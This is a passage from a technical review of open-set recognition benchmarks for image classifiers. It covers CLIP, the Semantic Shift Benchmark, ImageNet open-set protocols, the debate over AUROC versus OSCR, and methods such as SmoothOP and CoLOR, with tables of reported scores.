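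Detectors do not always benefit from having seen similar images or classes in pretraining. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with outlier exposure on YFCC photographs, they found no clear link between performance and the distance to the auxiliary images. They suggest that CLIP had already learned from those photographs, so training it to treat them as outliers damaged its features.

### What "unknown" means for a model trained on web images

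CLIP has no fixed set of classes. The user supplies a list of class names, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an unknown class as one that is missing from the list, whether or not it appeared in the training data.

One test shows a model each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice. The first time, the model's list of possible answers contains all 1,000 class names. The second time, the list lacks the correct name, so any answer is an error that the model should have withheld. The same photographs are known in one pass and unknown in the other, so both groups come from the same source. The task is to score correct answers from the first pass above the errors from the second.

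Six models from 2021 to 2023 did poorly. CLIP reached an AUROC of 79.7 with its softmax score, and the best model, LanguageBind, reached 85.4 with a score based on the entropy of the probabilities. These figures are not comparable with the AUROCs above, because they leave out misclassified known images. At a threshold that keeps 95% of its 31,023 correct answers, CLIP also accepts about 34,300 of the 50,000 forced errors (69%), so only 46.2% of the answers it accepts are correct. Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more names to the list lowered both accuracy and the ability to reject unknown images.

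Newer detectors built on pretrained networks still struggle when unknown classes resemble known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports this for CLIP on CIFAR-10 images, and Chen and colleagues report it for DINOv2 on aircraft models. Even if pretraining included a class, the detector evidently may not flag that class as unknown when it is missing from the list of known classes.

### When the contact is fair

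Koch and colleagues propose scoring familiar and unfamiliar unknowns separately. They split CIFAR-100 into 60 known classes, 20 background classes available for training, and 20 classes that appear only in the test. A "biased" score counts both kinds of unknown, and an "unbiased" score counts only the last 20 classes. Across six types of classifier and three datasets, two of which contain faces, training with background images improved the biased scores by up to 30% but usually improved the unbiased scores by much less.

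Which score is appropriate depends on the application. In face recognition, for example, an airport system will probably encounter people who were in its background data, so the biased score reflects its performance. A phone that unlocks for its owner will mostly encounter strangers, so the biased score is too optimistic.

It is likewise legitimate to tune a detector on unknown images, or to train it with them as auxiliary data, if the deployed system could have had them too and the test uses different unknown classes and image sources. A score is misleading when the detector was tuned on the test's own unknown images, or when a table compares detectors with and without auxiliary data and credits the difference to the method. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 scores obtained with Tiny Images as auxiliary data are a clear example, since most applications have no comparable collection.

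Pretrained models are useful partly because they have already seen many kinds of objects. A web-trained model can reject a porcupine because it has learned what porcupines look like, and CIFAR+50 measures this useful ability fairly. The benchmark does not measure how the model would treat an object it has never seen. Testing that would require objects that first appeared after the training images were collected, such as a newly released car.

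## Benchmarks that separate new classes from changed image style

In a cross-dataset test, the classes and the source of the images change together, so a detector can score well by reacting to either. Since 2021, researchers have built benchmarks that change the classes but not the image source, or the image style but not the classes. On these benchmarks, AUROC is about six to twelve points lower for new classes that resemble the known ones than for more distant ones. A detector can also flag drawings of known classes more reliably than photographs of new ones, which is a fault in an open-set classifier.

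### Whether the CIFAR tests have a right answer

Vaze and colleagues call the standard tests ill-posed, meaning that the training data do not determine which test images belong to a new class. In their example, a classifier is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then tested on a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both test animals are unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if the classes are dogs and cats. The training images fit either definition, so even a perfect learner could not choose between them.

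To recognise a new class, a model must distinguish features that can vary within a class, such as pose and lighting, from features that decide the label. Vaze and colleagues argue that the few broad classes of the CIFAR tests differ in so many ways that many features would separate them equally well, including meaningless low-level ones. Suppose a network tells ships from trucks mainly by how much blue a picture contains. It classifies most training images correctly and rejects a porcupine on brown leaves because the colours are wrong. Its CIFAR+10 score could match that of a network that has learned the features that define a ship.

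The pet example has limited relevance to CIFAR+10 because a porcupine is not an airplane, automobile, ship or truck at any level of detail. The question of breed or species arises only for test classes that might fall under a known one, such as the pickup trucks of CIFAR-100, which the usual version of CIFAR+10 leaves out. The CIFAR-10 training images also show how much each class can vary. For example, thousands of photographs of different dogs are all labelled "dog", which is evidence that breed does not matter. The pet example lacks this evidence because it shows only one breed per class.

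A detector may correctly reject an unknown image for the wrong reason. It could use traces of the dataset itself, such as resizing noise. These traces probably differ little between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the smoothness score of Tack and colleagues separated the two with an AUROC of only 52, against 91 for the shrunken Tiny ImageNet file. A detector could also use colours and textures that happen to go with the known classes, and these cues work just as well when all images come from one dataset. Splitting a collection of mixed objects into known and unknown classes therefore does not remove the problem.

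### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues address this with the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Three of its four datasets each cover variants of one kind of thing: bird species (CUB), car models (Stanford Cars) and aircraft variants (FGVC-Aircraft). Training a network to separate 100 bird species gives it ample evidence that species is the relevant distinction. The fourth dataset is ImageNet. The table gives the number of classes, with test images in brackets.

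| Collection | Known | Easy unknown | Medium unknown | Hard unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | – | 22 (923) |
| Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | – | 1,000 (50,000) |

The bird images carry labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species *i*, the list $m_i$ records how often each attribute appears, and the similarity of two species is

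$$S_{ij} = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\|m_i\| \, \|m_j\|}$$

If only three attributes are used (hooked bill, yellow breast and red feet), a known species with the frequencies (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to an unknown species with (0.6, 0.8, 0), and 0.19 to one with (0, 0.3, 0.9). Vaze and colleagues ranked the unknown species by similarity to the nearest known one and divided the ranking into easy, medium and hard groups. They tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the one with the most difficult unknowns, so the bird test is harder than a typical split.

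For aircraft, the benchmark uses the label hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. Easy unknowns share no manufacturer with any known aircraft, medium ones share a manufacturer but not a family, and hard ones share a family, as the A330-300 does with a known A330-200. The car groups follow the names in a similar way, and some hard cars differ from a known class only in model year. This is partly the pet problem again, because a network can learn that the year matters only if its training classes include such pairs. Vaze and colleagues call the car groups the most difficult to define, since similar names do not always mean similar looks.

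ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree. For each candidate class *u*, they added up its distances in the tree to all known classes:

$$D(u) = \sum_{c \in C} d(u, c)$$

They then sorted the candidates by this sum and chose 1,000 easy classes and 1,000 hard ones. The sum can underrate the difficulty of a class that closely resembles only one known class. A class two steps from one known class and 20 steps from the other 999 totals 19,982. A class 12 steps from all 1,000 totals 12,000 and counts as harder, although it closely resembles none of them. The bird ranking avoids this problem because it uses only the nearest known species.

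Networks for recognising birds, cars and aircraft usually start from ImageNet weights, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes. To control for this prior exposure, Vaze and colleagues started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places. They then trained it on images of 448×448 pixels.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the medium and hard groups merged into "hard". The car scores come from Wang and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark using ARPL with confusing samples.

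| Collection | MLS, easy | MLS, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| Cars | 94.0 | 82.2 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.0 |

The easy and hard scores use the same network and known test images, so the gaps of 5.9 to 11.8 points between them for MLS come from the unknown classes. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 points. The plain classifier is also competitive with ARPL, as it was on the CIFAR tests. It scores clearly higher on birds and aircraft and 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on cars and ImageNet.

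These gaps are large enough that class similarity alone could explain one of the cross-dataset results. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, Tajwar and colleagues found Tiny ImageNet 3.0 to 4.8 points easier to reject than CIFAR-100. The benchmark cannot show whether class similarity or image source caused that difference, because its bird and aircraft classes are much more alike than those of CIFAR-10. The details that separate them, such as the shape of a bill, would also largely disappear at 32×32 pixels.

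### Scores on birds and aircraft in 2026

Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, adjust label smoothing for each training image. Their method, SmoothOP, works with training losses that pull images of one class together in feature space and push other images away. With ordinary smoothing, every image gets the same coefficient ε. SmoothOP uses

$$\varepsilon_i = 2\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(-|\alpha|\, u_i)$$

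where $u_i$ is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With ε = 0.3 and |α| = 3, an image that the network gets right by a wide margin ($u_i$ = −0.9) receives a coefficient of 0.56, and one that it narrowly gets wrong ($u_i$ = 0.2) receives 0.21. Less smoothing means a stronger pull towards the image's own class, so the ambiguous images get the stronger pull. The intended result is compact classes with more empty space between them for unknown images.

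The AUROCs in the table use the maximum logit as the score. SpHOR, an earlier method from the same group, is the strongest of the four losses they added SmoothOP to.

| Training | Birds, easy | Birds, hard | Aircraft, easy | Aircraft, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpHOR | 82.2 | 70.9 | 85.9 | 76.9 |
| SpHOR with SmoothOP | 83.0 | 71.5 | 86.1 | 77.1 |
| Plain classifier of 2021 | 88.3 | 79.3 | 90.7 | 82.3 |

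SmoothOP adds 0.2 to 0.8 points, while the standard deviations over three runs range from 0.2 to 0.9. The largest reported gain, achieved with a weaker loss, is a 4.7% relative increase in the area under the OSCR curve, or three points.

SpHOR and SmoothOP both score well below the plain classifier that Vaze and colleagues trained five years earlier. Bahavan and colleagues write that they took their settings from that 2021 baseline, but they trained on 224×224 images for 200 epochs, whereas the baseline used 448×448 images and 600 epochs. Their best bird classifier classifies 77.3% of the known birds correctly, compared with 86.2% in 2021. The comparison between SpHOR and SmoothOP is fair because both ran under the same conditions, but it is weak evidence of whether either would improve a fully trained classifier. The copied baselines on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet caused the same problem, so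 a cleaner benchmark does not solve the problem of weak training.

### Changing the style and the classes separately

Wang and colleagues measure semantic shift and covariate shift on different test sets, using a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The tests for semantic shift come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The tests for covariate shift are ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, AUROC is the probability that an ordinary photograph gets a higher "known" score than an altered photograph or artistic rendition.

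| Test | What changes | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | image quality | 64.63 | 67.92 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-R | style | 80.53 | 86.71 | 87.04 |
| ImageNet, easy | classes | 80.16 | 80.28 | 79.76 |
| ImageNet, hard | classes | 75.01 | 75.05 | 74.96 |
| Birds, easy | classes | 88.11 | 88.29 | 88.81 |
| Birds, hard | classes | 79.43 | 79.33 | 79.06 |

Replacing MSP with MLS raises the scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R by 3.3 and 6.2 points, but changes the scores on new classes by at most 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues average all the tests and conclude that MLS and the energy score are better, but the gain in that average comes from changed image style, not new classes. An open-set detector should still accept a drawing of a truck as a truck, so a high score on ImageNet-R counts against it. MLS scores an ordinary photograph above a rendition of a known class in 87%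 of pairs, but above a photograph of an easy new class in only 80%.

MLS may still help with new classes. It beat MSP by 0.8 and 1.5 points in their own small same-dataset tests. On a cross-dataset test, however, a gain from MLS could come partly from its sensitivity to style, particularly when the unknowns are shrunken Tiny ImageNet images.

Rejecting a drawing can also be sensible if the classifier would have misnamed it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose outlier-aware accuracy, which depends on the label the classifier would have given. Accepting a blurred ship as "ship" counts as correct, and so does rejecting one the classifier would have called a truck. Rejecting a blurred ship that it would have named correctly counts as an error. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy is 66.1% for MSP, 65.8% for MLS and 65.5% for the energy score. The differences are tiny, but the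 order is the reverse of the AUROC ranking on altered images.

They also include another covariate test, Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds. Its scores are split into easy and hard, terms otherwise used for unknown species, so the test seems to change the classes as well. For that reason, it is not in the table above.

The design also doesn't test whether a detector can separate altered images of known classes from altered images of new ones. It compares ordinary photographs of known classes with altered images of known classes and with ordinary photographs of new classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the missing test would use Tiny ImageNet photographs of dogs and trucks as known images and other Tiny ImageNet photographs as unknown. Yang and colleagues came close to this test when they counted the overlapping Tiny ImageNet images as known, but most of their known images still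 came from CIFAR-10.

### Early and late layers

If a detector reacts to image statistics, the reaction should begin in the early layers of the network, whose filters respond mainly to edges and textures. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they recorded the largest activations in each block of a CIFAR-10 network. SVHN images already differed strongly from the known classes in early blocks, whereas held-out CIFAR-10 classes differed only in later ones, so the network responds differently to a new source of images than to a new class within one dataset. ARPL with confusing samples gave the same pattern as ordinary training, with better separation in the later blocks. With outlier exposure, the early activations for foreign datasets looked much like those for known images, and the separation appeared later. This may be why outlier exposure works so well on the small tests, since MLS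 uses only the final output.

The analysis has clear limits as a test of the ill-posedness argument. A maximum is a crude summary of thousands of activations, so two sets of images with the same maxima may still differ in other ways. Separation in late layers also does not prove that a network has recognised a new kind of object, because those layers can retain information about colour and texture. Most importantly, the foreign datasets did not include CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Running the same network on CIFAR-100 images would show whether CIFAR+10 behaves like a same-dataset test, as the MixUp results suggested, or more like SVHN.

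### Three tests within ImageNet

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2023) presents three tests built from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Each has known classes, unknown classes, and negative classes, which a method may use in training as examples of images to reject. The known and unknown test images both come from the ImageNet validation set, 50 per class, so a method cannot identify the unknown images by their source.

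| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In P3, the known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups of animals, plants and objects. Palechor and colleagues criticise the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark for separating classes by visual rather than semantic similarity. This seems to be a misreading, since the benchmark splits ImageNet classes by their distance in the class tree.

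A 2024 follow-up from the same group, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, reports AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on each protocol. The "with negatives" columns show results for a loss that, like outlier exposure, trains the network to give all known classes the same probability on negative images.

| Protocol | Closed-set accuracy (%) | MLS, unknown | MSP, unknown | MSP with negatives, unknown | MSP, negative | MSP with negatives, negative |
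|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 67.8 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 99.3 |
| P2 | 68.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 81.8 | 70.2 | 91.8 |
| P3 | 77.7 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 73.6 | 91.2 |

P1 has the lowest accuracy and the highest AUROC, because dog breeds are hard to tell apart but easy to tell from furniture. The correlation Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and rejection across the small tests therefore depends on the choice of tests.

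Training on negatives raised AUROC by 18 to 22 points on new images of the same classes and by 3 to 9 points on classes absent from training, where the gain was smallest on P3.

MLS scores 3.5 to 8.9 points higher than MSP on the unknown classes, whereas Wang and colleagues found near-ties with 1,000 known classes. The networks compared here were trained differently and had far fewer known classes, and nobody has tested which difference matters. MLS's advantage is largest when the unknown classes are most distant from the known ones. CIFAR+10, with its vehicles and animals, resembles P1 in having distant unknown classes, so a score near 98 there could reflect real detection of new classes. That score is a poor guide to cases like P3, where known and unknown classes belong to the same groups.

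### The dispute over AUROC

The 2024 follow-up "vigorously" discourages AUROC as an open-set measure, because it ignores whether the classifier names the known images correctly. Its example of a wrong conclusion concerns MLS, which has the highest AUROC on every protocol, for negative and unknown images alike. A reader might infer that no method beats it. (Vaze and colleagues claimed only that a well-trained classifier with MLS can match or beat the existing methods.)

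The ranking of methods can reverse at a fixed false positive rate. On P1, with the network trained on negatives, MLS has an AUROC of 97.9, compared with 95.4 for OpenMax, an older method that models how far images lie from their class average. But at a threshold that accepts 1% of the unknown images, OpenMax accepts and correctly classifies 58.6% of the known images, and MLS 49.6%.

P3 offers an even simpler case, because a single network with ordinary training supplies both scores:

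| Score | AUROC | Known images accepted and correctly named, at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.1 | 54.0% |
| MLS | 83.6 | 51.9% |

A likely reason is how MLS and MSP score images that the network confuses with another known class. Such an image may have two high logits, which give it a high MLS but a low MSP. If the predicted label is wrong, accepting the image still improves AUROC but not the correct classification rate. Vaze and colleagues saw the same reversal on the TinyImageNet 20/180 test. With their 100-epoch recipe, MLS had the higher AUROC (69.6 against 68.9), while MSP had the larger area under the OSCR curve (51.4 against 50.7).

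Palechor and colleagues also reject macro-F1. In the version they criticise, researchers tune a separate threshold for each class on the test set, so one image can count as both known and unknown. Yoshihashi and colleagues avoid this by using a single fixed threshold, but their macro-F1 still treats accepting an unknown image like any other mistake, which is the other objection Palechor and colleagues raise.

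AUROC is worth keeping because it measures only the detection of unknown images, and a paper can report closed-set accuracy beside it. OSCR combines the two, so a classifier may score higher only because it classifies known images more accurately. On ImageNet, for example, ARPL has a higher AUROC than MLS on both the easy and the hard classes but a smaller area under the OSCR curve (66.3 against 67.0 on the easy classes and 63.0 against 63.4 on the hard ones), partly because its accuracy is 0.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues kept AUROC because they found that other measures correlated strongly with it.

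Scores at very low false positive rates are also noisy. P2 has 2,750 unknown images, so at a rate of 0.1%, about three of them determine the threshold. Even at a rate of 10%, the leading method on P2 correctly classifies 50.20% of the 1,500 known images and the best MLS result is 50.13%, a difference of one image. The follow-up is right that such a table doesn't show MLS to be better in general, but it also gives little evidence that any other method is.

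The correct classification rate at a tolerable false positive rate is the more useful measure for choosing a system. AUROC, reported with closed-set accuracy, is better for testing whether a CIFAR-10 classifier detects new classes or a new image source, because naming the known images more accurately does not itself raise AUROC. Bahavan and colleagues use OSCR as their primary measure but also report AUROC and closed-set accuracy.

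### When the known classes change too

In all the CIFAR tests, the known test images come from the same distribution as the training images. In practice, familiar objects may also look different. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) study this case in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. The learner gets labelled training images and an unlabelled set of new images containing known classes in a changed mix and one new class.

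Their test with scene photographs (SUN397) uses broad indoor categories, such as workplaces, as known classes and outdoor scenes as new ones. Each indoor category covers several narrower types of scene, and the training and test sets contain these in different proportions. A "workplace" class could be mostly offices in the training set and mostly factories in the test set.

A common approach trains a network to tell the unlabelled images from the training images and treats whatever looks typical of the unlabelled set as new. If the mix of known scenes has also changed, this domain discriminator may flag factories, a known class, along with mountains, the new one. CoLOR, by Chaudhari and colleagues, starts from several guesses of how large a share of the unlabelled images is new. For each guess, it learns to flag about that share while flagging as few training images as possible. It keeps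 the version that flags the most unlabelled images without flagging more than a small, fixed share of held-out training images. Flagging factories would break this limit because the training set contains some. CoLOR therefore needs every known type of scene to appear in training and the new class to be separable from the known ones.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

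| Method | Learns from the unlabelled test images | Known classes unchanged | Known classes shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL with MLS | no | 84 | 71 |
| Class anchor clustering | no | 88 | 80 |
| Domain discriminator | yes | 100 | 91 |
| CoLOR | yes | 100 | 98 |
| ZOC, CLIP with generated class names | no | 82 | 82 |

The shift lowers ARPL's score by 13 points and CoLOR's by two. Comparing the two methods directly is unfair because CoLOR has access to the test images and ARPL does not, so the drop within each row is more informative. ZOC's score does not drop because it does not train on the source images. Better features also help. A classifier trained only on the source images correctly classified 72% of the shifted images from known classes with a ResNet-50 and 97% with CLIP features.

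Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the methods that learn from the unlabelled images detect the new class less well as it becomes rarer. The number of unknown images can affect AUROC for these methods because each image's score depends on the other images.

CoLOR loses nearly all of its advantage on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a shift in the mix of subclasses. Its AUROC is 77, against 76 for ARPL, and its OSCR is 59, against 61. This experiment is the closest to the standard CIFAR tests, but its unknown images come from CIFAR-100, and no scores are reported for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

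For such a classifier, the scene results suggest a drop in AUROC that neither CIFAR+10 nor a test against Tiny ImageNet measures. If a changed mix of known images lowers their "known" scores, more of them score below the unknown images, and AUROC drops even though the unknown images are the same. An AUROC of 97.9 on CIFAR+10 is therefore probably optimistic for a setting where the ships and trucks also differ from those in the training set.
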